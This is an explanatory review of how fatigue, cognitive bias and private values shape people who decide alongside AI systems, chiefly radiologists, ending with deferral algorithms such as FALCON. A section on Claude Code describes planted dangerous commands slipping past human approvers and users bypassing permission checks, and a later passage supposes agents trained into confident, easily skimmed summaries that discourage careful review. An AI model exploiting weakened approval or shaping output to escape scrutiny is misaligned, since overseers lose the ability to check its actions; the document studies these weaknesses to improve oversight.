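# Fatigue, bias and private values in people who decide together with AI systems

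## The joint decision system and three kinds of human limit

In a joint decision system, a person and an AI system both affect one decision. One example is a doctor who reads scans with software that marks suspicious areas, and another is a loan officer who consults a model's estimate of credit risk. The result depends on the software's accuracy, but also on how much the person can attend to, how they weigh the software's output, and what they care about but never state. Research has mostly looked at the software. In radiology, most studies evaluate algorithms in isolation rather than in use by radiologists, according to the review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026).

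### A radiologist and an AI system

Germany's national breast cancer screening programme is a large-scale example of radiologists working with AI. Two radiologists independently read four X-ray images of each woman. If either finds them suspicious, both meet a head radiologist in a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The work is repetitive, with hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. The radiologists chose for each examination whether to use an AI system called Vara MG. The programme found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one reader used the system and 5.7 when neither did, with about the same rate of recalls. Because the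 examinations were not randomly assigned, these rates depend on a statistical correction for who used the system and on which examinations.

A clinic can combine a radiologist and an AI system in three main ways. One is advice. Steyvers and Kumar's *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes this as the AI system offering predictions or explanations while the person makes the final decision. Vara's "safety net" works this way. The radiologist first reads the examination without help. If the radiologist calls it unsuspicious but the system has scored it as highly suspicious, an alert marks the region in question and prompts the radiologist to accept or reject the suggestion. In the German study, radiologists saw this alert on 2,233 examinations and accepted it on 1,077, and 204 of those acceptances led to a cancer diagnosis.

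Vara also gives advice before the reading starts. It tagged 56.7% of examinations "normal" in the worklist, and radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations, compared with 30 seconds on untagged ones. Part of that gap must exist because the tagged images are easier to read. But seeing the tag first can also make a reader less careful. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may exploit automation bias, which means following an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it, or missing a problem because the system raised no alert.

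Instead of advising, the system can divide the cases, deciding some alone and handing the rest to the person. Each hand-over is called a deferral, and the share of cases the system keeps is its coverage. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the examinations tagged normal, a coverage of 56.7%. Detection would still have been 16.7% above the rate without AI, even though the system would have missed 20 cancers that radiologists in the AI group found among the tagged examinations. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a similar retrospective estimate from Norway. If radiologists read only the scans that an AI system rated high-risk, they would read about 70% fewer scans but miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

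The MASAI trial in Sweden, with about 106,000 women, used AI more cautiously. The AI system's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, so a person still saw every case and coverage in the strict sense was zero. The system also advised radiologists by marking suspicious findings. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 44% less reading work and 29% more detected cancers than under standard reading, and 82 cancers that appeared between screening rounds, compared with 93 under standard reading.

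In the remaining arrangement, approval, the system proposes a complete answer and the person signs it off. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied 11,980 readings in which radiologists worked from a report drafted by software. Documentation was 15.5% more efficient, and other radiologists' ratings of accuracy did not change. Approval can also happen in stages. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists edited the AI system's draft, then a senior radiologist revised and finalised it. Approval is similar to advice, but the radiologist sees the draft before forming a view, whereas a safety-net alert appears afterwards, and a radiologist who leaves the draft unchanged has accepted it.

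These differences are large enough to make averages misleading. The systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports 13.8% more detected cancers in a study where AI supported a single reader, but only 4% more in a trial where it replaced one of two readers. The review pools these two with MASAI but advises against using the pooled figure because the trials addressed different questions. Vague roles may also do harm. Pranav Rajpurkar, who has proposed separating the roles of AI systems and radiologists, described radiologists in a Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) press release as "afraid to trust AI fully, but too reliant to ignore it". To assign roles well, a designer needs to predict what the radiologist will do in each.

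### The human model

A human model is a formal rule that makes this prediction. Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2022), in *Modeling Human Behavior Part II*, give the practical reason to build one: an AI system that works in a team with people has to anticipate their choices before it can settle which tasks to take on and which to leave to them. In its general form the rule is a probability:

P(a | x, m, c, v)

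This is the probability that the person takes action a, given four things. For the radiologist, the symbols stand for the following.

- **a** is the action: recalling the woman or not, accepting an alert or rejecting it.
- **x** is the case: the images, and anything else about the woman that bears on the diagnosis.
- **m** is the AI system's output, such as an alert, a tag or a draft report. The absence of an alert counts as an output too, since a radiologist who knows that the safety net is running may take comfort from it.
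- **c** is the radiologist's condition: how tired they are, how long they have worked, how much time this examination can have.
- **v** is the radiologist's values, for instance how bad a missed cancer is compared with a needless recall.

The rule gives a probability rather than a fixed answer because the same radiologist may read the same images differently on two days, and because no model contains everything that matters. The AI system has a record of m, a and part of x. The quantities c and v are hidden states, which means that they affect behaviour but the system cannot look them up and has to infer them.

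Such a model can easily leave something out. Some radiologists in the German study read all the normal-tagged examinations in Vara's viewer, then switched to their older software for the rest. According to feedback sessions, they switched because the consensus conference ran more smoothly when all the readers had annotated in the same viewer, and because Vara's viewer could not enlarge all four images at once for part of the study. In a usage log, the same habit looks like distrust of the AI system on difficult cases. It was common enough to raise the share of normal-tagged examinations to 59.4% in the AI group, against 53.3% in the control group, and Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan because of it.

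### Capacity, belief and value

Three kinds of human limit enter the formula at different steps of the decision. First, the radiologist takes in some evidence from the images. The radiologist then uses that evidence and the AI system's output to form a belief b, here the probability that the woman has cancer. Finally, the radiologist picks the best action given b and v.

Fatigue is a fall in performance that sustained work causes and rest can reverse. It acts on the first step, so the reader takes in less of what the images show. Limited attention has the same effect on a rested reader who has only a few seconds, and formal theories of limited computation describe this trade-off between effort and accuracy. A cognitive bias, which is a systematic departure of a person's judgement from what the evidence supports, acts on the next step. A biased reader may see everything in the images and still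 draw the wrong conclusion. Values act on the last step, where they change which action is best given the reader's belief without changing the belief itself.

Suppose a radiologist counts a missed cancer as k times as bad as a needless recall, and let b be the probability that the woman has cancer. Recalling her is the better choice when b × k is greater than 1 − b, which means when b is greater than 1/(k + 1). To take two invented values, the threshold is 4% when k = 24 and 10% when k = 9.

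Suppose the images and the alert together support a 6% chance of cancer. A rested, unbiased radiologist with k = 24 accepts the alert. A tired colleague with the same values overlooks a faint cluster of calcium specks, estimates 2%, and rejects the alert. Another colleague, who is rested, sees the specks but gives the alert too little weight, so also estimates 2% and rejects it. A radiologist with k = 9 sees everything and estimates 6%, but rejects it too. The software logs all three rejections identically.

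A break might have changed the tired reader's answer, and feedback on how often alerts prove right might have changed the answer of the reader who underweighted the alert. Neither would help the radiologist with k = 9, who has made no mistake. Calling that rejection an error assumes that somebody else's k is the correct one. Private values are what a person cares about in a decision, and how strongly, when the AI system cannot observe it. They are therefore a limit on what the system can know, not a defect in the person. Steyvers and Kumar note that writing utility functions that reflect human values is still a challenge. AI systems that could do it would not need to guess what a person values.

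In screening, the right k is open to dispute. With AI support, the German programme detected 1.4 cases of ductal carcinoma in situ per 1,000 women, against 0.8 without it. This is an early form of cancer that has not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these growths would never have become dangerous, and it will take years of follow-up to estimate how many. Radiologists who agree on the facts can therefore still disagree about how much detecting one is worth. But a hospital does not have to accept every k, because a radiologist who rejects alerts in order to go home early is also acting on private values.

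Beliefs and values are harder to separate than they look in the formula. *BIASeD* (Gulati, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) sorts cognitive biases by the stage of thinking at which they arise, and one of its five stages is assigning value. For example, people value things they made themselves more than the same things made by others. A radiologist who rewrites a sound AI draft in their own words may be showing this bias or may just care about the wording, and I doubt any formula could distinguish the two.

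### One rejected alert, two explanations

Private values are also easy to confuse with private information, meaning facts about the case that the person knows and the AI system does not. A radiologist might reject a safety-net alert on a patch of distorted tissue for either reason. The radiologist may agree with the system about the chance of cancer but think that a recall at that probability does more harm than good, counting the anxiety, the biopsies and the treatment of growths that would never have spread. Or the radiologist may know from the woman's file that she had an operation on that breast two years ago, and the scar explains the distortion. Vara computes its score from current and earlier images, so a note in the file would not affect it.

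The AI system should draw different conclusions in the two cases. If values explain the rejection, the same radiologist will probably reject other alerts of similar strength, including those for women with no scar. If the file explains it, the rejection is evidence about this woman but tells the system little about the next one. A system that mistakes a rejection based on the scar for a preference will hold back alerts that the radiologist would have wanted. The opposite mistake is worse in one respect, because the system will treat a rejection based on preference as evidence of healthy tissue and will become less accurate if its developers train it on such rejections.

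Radiologists in the German study rejected the alert on 1,156 examinations. Eisemann and colleagues do not know whether these were sound decisions or missed cancers, and plan to investigate with two to three years of follow-up. The follow-up will show which of the women had cancer, but not why the radiologists rejected the alerts. When a radiologist believes the chance of cancer is 6% and decides against a recall, there will be no cancer about 94 times in 100, even if the radiologist has no private information.

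### From bounded rationality to biases, and a reply

The idea that a theory of choice should include the chooser's limits goes back to Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Economic theory had assumed that people have ample knowledge, stable preferences and the skill to compute the best available option. Simon saw no evidence that people perform these computations in choices that are at all complex. He proposed treating limits on computation as constraints on choice, just as an animal's top speed limits where it can go. This approach came to be known as bounded rationality, which means choosing as well as one can with limited time, attention and computation. Simon's list of the elements of choice already separates the options a person considers, the information about the outcomes each could lead to, and the value placed on each outcome.

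His example of a house sale also shows how one ingredient can be mistaken for another. The seller regards $15,000 as acceptable and takes the first offer that reaches it. If offers arrive one at a time and he has to answer each before he sees the next, he may accept $16,000 even though a later buyer would have paid $25,000. An observer might conclude that he does not care about the extra $9,000, when in fact he was unable to compare the two offers.

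Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, described how people judge probabilities with a few rules of thumb, or heuristics, which are usually helpful but sometimes lead to "severe and systematic errors". In one experiment, people read short personality sketches and estimated the chance that each described an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some had heard that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the odds of "engineer" are the odds in the group multiplied by a factor for how much better the sketch fits an engineer than a lawyer. That factor is the same in both conditions, so the odds should differ by (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4 times. But people gave essentially the same answers in both conditions. Even when a sketch contained no useful information, they answered 50%, whichever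 group they had heard about. In screening, where about 6 women in 1,000 turn out to have cancer, a reader who went only by how much a shadow resembles a tumour would badly overestimate the chance of cancer.

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, objected that this research had made heuristics look like faulty thinking, even though a simple rule can be more accurate than a complex one. In one of their examples, take-the-best, a person judging which of two cities is larger goes through the clues in order of reliability, stops at the first one that separates the cities, and ignores the rest. Across 20 studies, this rule predicted new cases better than multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the clues. Take-the-best used 2.4 clues on average, and regression used 7.7. Regression fitted the known data better but predicted new data worse because it had also fitted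 chance patterns in the known data.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to a radiologist working with a modern AI system. Simple rules of this kind do well when outcomes are hard to predict and examples are few, whereas Vara's developers had more than two million images. Still, the reply means that a human model should not classify a radiologist as biased just for checking two features and stopping. Whether that is a bias depends on how often those two features give the right answer in the women who come to be screened.

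## How fatigue, monotony and disuse change a person's accuracy

The human model includes a term for the person's condition, which changes at several speeds. Attention can slip within half an hour of monotonous watching, tiredness builds up over a shift, and a skill may fade over months without practice. Rest restores attention and relieves tiredness but does not bring back a lost skill, so an AI system that sees its partner's accuracy falling has to work out the cause before it can respond sensibly.

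### Watching for rare signals

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force found that radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory and published his results in 1948. Observers watched a special clock for two hours and reported each time its hand jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended limiting such shifts to 30 minutes. Psychologists call this increase in errors with time on task the vigilance decrement. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, counted 608 studies of it in a medical database, but only four in real workplaces.

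There are two rival explanations for why observers become less accurate the longer they watch. One is that watching drains a limited mental resource faster than the observer can restore it. The other is that the task gives the observer too little to do, so attention drifts. The decline is greatest when events come quickly or when observers must compare each event with one they remember, which fits the depletion account. More varied displays reduce the decline, which fits the boredom account. Breaks often help, but this is consistent with both accounts, because a break restores a resource and also interrupts the monotony.

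The dispute matters to a clinic that uses AI to remove the easy normal scans. The radiologist should do better on the more interesting cases that remain if the problem is boredom, but will tire sooner if it is depletion, because those cases are hard.

### Hours of mammograms

Safety rules already build on the laboratory results. Screeners are supposed to take a break every 10 to 15 minutes under guidance for English cervical screening, and every 20 to 30 minutes under European rules for airport baggage screening. But in the laboratory, missing a jump of the clock hand harms nobody, and in most experiments the researcher sets the pace, whereas radiologists can look at an image for as long as they need to.

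Taylor-Phillips and colleagues tested whether the decrement appears under those conditions, using records from 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women in England. The records came from a trial in which, for half the women, the second expert read each batch in the reverse of the first expert's order. Women who came late in the batch for one expert came early for the other, so the researchers could check that the later women were not simply healthier. The experts took breaks when they liked.

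Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that experts reading women's screening images became faster and recalled fewer women as they read more cases without a break of at least 20 minutes. The average time per woman fell from 73.7 seconds at the start to 55.1 seconds by the 200th woman. The recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because of fewer false alarms. The number of cancers detected did not change significantly. The researchers concluded that screening programmes should let experts read up to 200 women's images without interruption if they wish.

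The null result on cancers does not rule out a substantial fall in detection. For every five further women, the estimated odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 women, or 40 such steps, this compounds to an estimated 8% fall in the odds, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise.

In Norway, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) did detect a fall, in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*. Across 2.9 million readings, radiologists correctly flagged an estimated 4.0 cancers per 1,000 at the tenth position in a batch and 3.6 at the 200th. This 10% drop is well inside the English study's interval, so the two studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest.

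Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell signals from noise, helps to interpret the drop. It starts from sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom the reader flags, and specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the reader clears. From these it derives two quantities:

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity)

t = −½ × [z(sensitivity) + z(1 − specificity)]

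The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(97.5%) is about 1.96. The quantity d′ measures how well the reader can tell cancer from normal tissue, and the threshold t sets how much evidence the reader needs before flagging anything. Applying the formulas to the Norwegian estimates gives the last two columns below.

| Position in batch | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | t |
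|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.6% | 94.8% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 150 | 85.9% | 95.9% | 2.82 | 0.33 |
| 300 | 82.4% | 96.8% | 2.78 | 0.46 |

After 290 more cases, the radiologists could tell cancer from normal tissue almost as well as before, but they had become more reluctant to flag it. Sensitivity here excludes cancers that both readers missed. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found the same shift in threshold in England. Backmann and colleagues discuss the possibility that a long run of normal images causes the shift by lowering the reader's expectation that the next will show cancer. Breaks partly undo the shift. English experts recalled about 4.7% of women just after a break of 20 minutes or more, and 5% at the start of a working day.

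The AI system should expect a radiologist deep into a batch to reject more borderline alerts, including some that should have been accepted. A model in which the radiologist simply becomes less accurate with every case would predict the extra misses, but it would also wrongly predict more false alarms.

### Shifts and working weeks

The evidence of harm is better over a whole shift, at least among residents (doctors training in a specialty). *Fatigue in radiology*, a review, describes a study by Ruutiainen and colleagues in which ten radiology residents worked more than ten hours at a stretch. In the last two hours, 2% of their preliminary readings differed from the final ones in a way that could affect the patient, compared with 1% earlier. The review also covers a study of 2.9 million examinations by Hanna and colleagues, who found more major discrepancies late in shifts. Cases were not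 randomly assigned in either study, and harder ones may arrive late.

Across 117,402 reports that radiology residents drafted between 2017 and 2020, the drafts resembled their supervisors' corrected versions less as the day shift went on. Jaccard similarity, which measures the overlap between two texts on a scale from 0 to 1, fell on Fridays from 0.85 at 8 am to 0.69 at 5 pm. Average similarity was lower on Fridays than on any other weekday. Similarity rose for a while after lunch and when a rested resident joined the shift, as would be expected if fatigue caused the decline.

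The supervisors were also working late on Friday, though, and heavy edits may correct poor style rather than a wrong diagnosis. The pattern is much clearer in averages than in single reports. The hourly averages have a correlation of −0.93 with time of day, but the standard deviation among individual reports at 8 am on Fridays was 0.24, more than the whole fall over the day, so an AI system could not conclude from one messy draft that its author was tired.

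Kliewer, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *Diurnal variation of major error rates*, found that errors in reading abdominal and pelvic CT scans were most frequent on Mondays rather than Fridays. *Resident faculty overnight discrepancy rates* (2021) reports no decline in residents' accuracy over seven consecutive night shifts, contrary to the study's hypothesis.

Time of day has its own effect on accuracy, which is easy to mistake for fatigue. Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of time of day on radiology image interpretations*, analysed test readings by 197 radiologists at workshops during medical conferences. Each radiologist judged 60 mammograms, 40 of them normal. Specificity, the share of normal mammograms correctly judged normal, was 82.74% between 8 and 10 am, 71.70% between 10 am and noon, 81.39% between 2 and 4 pm, and 73.95% between 4 and 6 pm. The difference between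 the two morning periods amounts to four or five of the 40 normal mammograms. Time of day had no significant effect on how many lesions the radiologists found.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites these figures as a decline in performance over time, to motivate an algorithm that divides cases between a person and an AI system. But each of the 197 radiologists produced only one set of readings, so the late-morning readers were different people from the early-morning ones. Alshabibi and colleagues adjusted for experience and specialist training, but that cannot remove every difference between people who sign up for different sessions. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Reading mammograms focus on early morning and mid afternoon*, they also set aside fatigue as an explanation for differences within the two-hour sessions. They suggested that late-morning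 readers were more cautious and called an image abnormal if they had any doubt.

Allegretto, in *Time of day may increase odds of DBT recalls*, describes a study in clinical practice that also found more recalls later in the day. The odds of recall rose by 7% with each hour when radiologists read digital breast tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional kind of mammogram, and the researchers linked this to less-experienced readers. Recalls therefore seem to become more frequent as the day goes on but less frequent within a batch. A model with a single fatigue score that rises throughout the working day could not reproduce both trends.

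### The hungry judges

The most famous evidence that tiredness changes expert decisions comes from Israeli parole boards. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, analysed 1,112 rulings. Two food breaks split each day into three sessions. Favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the break. They cautiously suggested that repeated decisions wear judges down, so that they take the easier course of refusing the request.

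This follows only if strong and weak cases are equally likely to come late in a session. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a panel judge, and were told that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Those prisoners are less likely to get parole. Danziger and colleagues replied that the downward trend remained after they controlled for legal representation. Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they did not report whether the trend was still as steep.

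Glöckner's own objection works even if the cases come in random order. Favourable rulings took 7.37 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.21. Suppose that a judge who never tires wants to finish before lunch, and so avoids starting a case that looks long. With plenty of time left, the judge starts every case, and 36% of rulings are favourable. With five minutes left, only 12% of the favourable cases would fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. The favourable share among the cases that fit is then

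(0.36 × 0.12) ÷ (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 13%

In Glöckner's simulations, a perfectly consistent judge puts off longer cases until after the break, which raises the share of favourable rulings at the start of the next session. The simulations produced a decline in favourable rulings similar in shape and size to the real one.

The simulation shows only that good time management could have produced the pattern. Danziger and colleagues maintain that board members did not know the details of the next case. Glöckner therefore also simulated judges with no foresight, and added two features of the original data: similar rulings tended to follow each other, and the researchers had dropped the last 5% of cases in each session. This still produced a decline, but only of about 15%. To produce the full effect, judges would therefore need a rough idea of how long the next case will take, perhaps from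 the thickness of the file.

The size of the original effect is a reason to doubt it. A fall from 65% to 5% corresponds to a standardised difference of 1.96, more than twice the usual cut-off for a large effect in psychology. The proposed mechanism was ego depletion, the theory that self-control and decision-making draw on a limited mental resource. When 23 laboratories tried to reproduce ego depletion with 2,142 participants, they found a standardised difference of 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A day of parole hearings might well deplete people more than a short laboratory task does, but the effect would have to be about fifty times as large. Lakens (2017), in *Impossibly hungry judges*, was also surprised by the size of the effect and considered Glöckner's mechanism more plausible.

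A later economic analysis, which relied on the arbitrary order in which prisoners appeared, found a similar but weaker pattern, so a smaller effect may still exist. In healthcare, however, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues found no evidence that judgement worsened among staff at a national telephone advice service (*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, 2025). They note that most studies reporting decision fatigue looked for patterns in existing data without preregistering their analysis.

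The parole result matters here because people use it to argue for joint decision systems. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) describes how legal writers cite hungry judges to counter worries about biased software. If the boards were mostly managing their time well, software that "corrected" their late rulings would be correcting for a statistical artifact of the scheduling.

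### Approving an AI agent's actions

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, have created a new kind of repetitive decision. Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask users for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor hired by the company replaced one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

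Many in the industry call this approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity regard it as a central weakness of human oversight, because users get used to the prompts and approve them without scrutiny. But getting used to prompts is a habit and differs from fatigue, which rest can reverse. Users may also approve the prompts because they have good reason to trust the agent.

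The 97% figure is compatible with all of these. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous (an invented rate), a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts. At ten seconds a prompt, that reviewer would spend nearly three hours reading for each dangerous command caught. That time would be worth spending to save a company's customer database, but not a scratch file. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. This suggests that they have not stopped paying attention altogether, although a plan gives people more to disagree with than a routine command does.

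The test with planted commands is more informative because approving them was clearly wrong. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain that decline, as could habit or a reasonable inference from 50 harmless prompts that the next would be harmless too. Some of the decline may also reflect differences between testers, since those who clicked fastest would be overrepresented in the late results if they got through the most prompts. Anthropic does not report whether it chose at random when to swap in a dangerous command.

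The testers already missed about 83% of dangerous commands early on, before they had much time to tire, so fatigue can explain at most the further decline. The early misses probably had more to do with the testers' existing habits, or with having nothing to lose, since they were not working on their own projects. A developer whose own files are at risk might read more carefully. Still, 62% of Claude Code's real users have at some point bypassed the permission checks or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands, so they probably don't read every prompt that remains.

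A better experiment would vary one possible cause at a time. If fatigue is the cause, users' catch rate should recover after a break. A habit should persist after a night's sleep, and trust should fall once the user has seen the agent try something dangerous. Until someone runs such a test, "approval fatigue" is a misleading name for the observed effect, and adding breaks may not help much.

Anthropic replaced most approval prompts with the classifier, which now blocks risky actions by default for many subscribers. The company had an interest in the result, since its customers dislike interruptions. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, it found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users mostly chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of that gap.

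### Losing a skill through disuse

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the damage goes further than inattention and that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their thesis extends what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less able the operator is to step in when the machine fails.

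The argument is that an agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can review them, so users fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. They gradually lose track of what the agent is doing. Because they no longer do the task themselves, they also lose the knowledge needed to judge the agent's work, and newcomers may never acquire it. Finally, developers may train the next agent on users' approvals. If tired or detached users approve whatever sounds fluent, training will favour agents that produce confident, easily skimmed summaries, which makes careful review less likely.

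There is good evidence that people take shortcuts, but Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop only as a potential problem and do not measure it. They also rely on developers' own reports of losing concentration. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts and the user is expected to authorise each step in a plan that is already under way. That difference is real, but it shows only that adapting is harder. Users who reject 39% of plans may already be adapting by saving their attention for the decisions where it matters most.

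*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, offers more direct evidence of lost skill. It compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI to help doctors spot polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

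The study was observational and compared two periods, without assigning some doctors to use AI and others to work without it, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of the difference. Even if AI was the cause, three months is a short time to forget how to find polyps. The doctors may instead have got used to the software pointing them out, and searched less actively when it was off. Regular practice without AI, with feedback on missed polyps, might show which happened, because a lapsed habit of searching should return faster than a lost skill.

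A tired doctor still knows what a flat polyp looks like and will recognise one again after a night's sleep, but a doctor who has lost the skill through disuse can't recognise one reliably even when rested, and only practice can restore the skill. A model of the person's condition therefore needs at least two separate quantities, one that changes quickly, worsening with work and recovering with rest, and one that changes slowly, improving with practice and declining without it.

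Some of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues list, such as enforced breaks and moving people between tasks, address the quick effects of fatigue and monotony. Others, such as regular work without AI, address the slower loss of skill through disuse. Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer notices, much as airport security inserts images of fake weapons among real luggage. Planted errors would reveal a decline in accuracy, but they would reveal its cause only if the reviewer took the test both before and after a rest.

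When an AI system takes over cases to spare a tired radiologist, the radiologist also gets less practice. The division of work that produces the fewest errors today could therefore leave the clinic with a less skilled radiologist next year.

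## Dividing cases when the human's accuracy changes

An AI system that divides cases with a person needs a rule for when to defer to them. The usual rule compares the person's accuracy with the system's and treats the person's accuracy as constant. Two methods from 2026 drop that assumption. FALCON uses an assumed fatigue curve, while EDA-L2D learns from the person's record of right and wrong answers.

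### The standard deferral rule

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the rule that both methods extend. They train a classifier, which picks an answer, together with a rejector, which chooses whether the classifier or the person decides. If every error counts the same, the best rejector defers case x exactly when

P(person is right | x) ≥ max P(y | x)

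The right-hand side is the probability of the most likely answer y, which is also the best classifier's chance of being right. If the classifier would be right on 80% of scans like this one and the radiologist on 85%, the scan goes to the radiologist. The radiologist's advantage may come from private information. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) proves that, with several experts, the best rule is to follow whoever has the highest chance of being right.

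The assumption that the person's accuracy stays constant comes in through the training data. Each example consists of a case, its true answer and the person's answer, and the derivation assumes that the person's answers to a given case come from one fixed distribution. The examples don't record when the person answered, so the rejector learns an average over times when the person was fresh and times when they were tired. Mozannar and Sontag also allow a penalty for consulting the person, but it depends on the case and not on how many cases the person has already had.

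### Limits on workload

The simplest way to protect a person from overwork is to cap the number of cases they receive. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) divides the cases into batches, such as working days, and sets a maximum number of cases per expert in each batch, because a reasonable monthly total can still include some impossible days. But a cap treats the person as equally accurate up to the limit and unavailable beyond it.

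Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, instead assume that a person's accuracy falls as they are given more cases. Their system considers a whole batch at once. For every possible workload of w cases, it calculates how much the expected loss from errors would fall for each case if the person decided it, and selects the w cases with the largest reductions. It then compares these plans and picks the one with the lowest expected loss.

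They tested the method on a simulated radar screen, where a false alarm lost 8 points and a missed hostile object lost 12. If the software gives an object a 40% chance of being hostile, either answer has an expected loss of 4.8 points. A person who follows the experiment's instructions perfectly detects 87% of hostile objects and raises false alarms on 4.6% of the others, for an expected loss of about 0.8, so referring the object to that person saves 4 points. At a 5% chance of being hostile, a referral saves only about 0.2.

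With 14 participants, this method produced clearly lower costs than a rule that referred cases at random. But both rules used the same estimates of how workload affects people, so the result is evidence that choosing the right cases helps, and little evidence of the value of modelling workload. In the simulations, a version that always referred the same number of well-chosen cases did almost as well as the full method.

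The experiment also measured time pressure rather than fatigue, which depends on what the person did earlier in the day. Participants could rest between two-minute rounds, and the software guessed at random on any object they had not reached. A simple model in which people need 12 seconds per object, and so finish ten per round, roughly reproduced their error rates.

### FALCON's fatigue curve

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, call their method FALCON. It keeps a counter ρ of the cases the person has decided in the current session. The counter goes up by one when the person decides a case and stays the same when the AI system does. The person's accuracy w then follows one of two formulas. During a short warm-up, until the counter reaches ρ_peak, accuracy rises:

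w(ρ) = w_start + (w_peak − w_start) × (ρ / ρ_peak)²

After that it falls along an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

w(ρ) = w_floor + (w_peak − w_floor) ÷ (1 + e^(k(ρ − ρ_mid)))

Here k sets how steeply accuracy falls, and ρ_mid is the inflection point, where accuracy is halfway between peak and floor. One of the paper's example curves starts at 0.8, peaks at 0.95 and has a floor of 0.5, with k = 0.09. In a session of 100 cases, the peak comes after two or three cases and the inflection at 50. After 20 cases, e^(0.09 × (20 − 50)) is about 0.067, so accuracy is 0.5 + 0.45 ÷ 1.067, or about 0.92. It falls to 0.725 after 50 cases and 0.53 after 80.

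An AI system that always has an 80% chance of being right becomes more accurate than the person after about 42 cases. If the person decides the first 42 of 100 cases and the AI system decides the rest, about 84% of the answers are right, compared with 80% for the AI system alone and 72% for the person alone. If the standard rule were trained on data from the person's full sessions, it would use their 72% average and never defer to them.

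The curve's exact shape is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues take the sigmoid partly from research on subjective mental workload, which measures how loaded people feel and doesn't directly measure their accuracy. They also note that performance on simple, repetitive tasks often decays exponentially, fastest at the start. Accuracy in screening for rare cancers may be closer to that pattern.

### Why a deferral now costs accuracy later

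Under the standard rule, each case is a separate decision. In FALCON, every deferral moves the person one step along the curve and so affects all the cases they get afterwards.

Suppose the person has already decided ρ cases, is past the warm-up, and will receive D more later in the session. Deferring the current case as well pushes each of those D cases one step further along. The expected loss across them is

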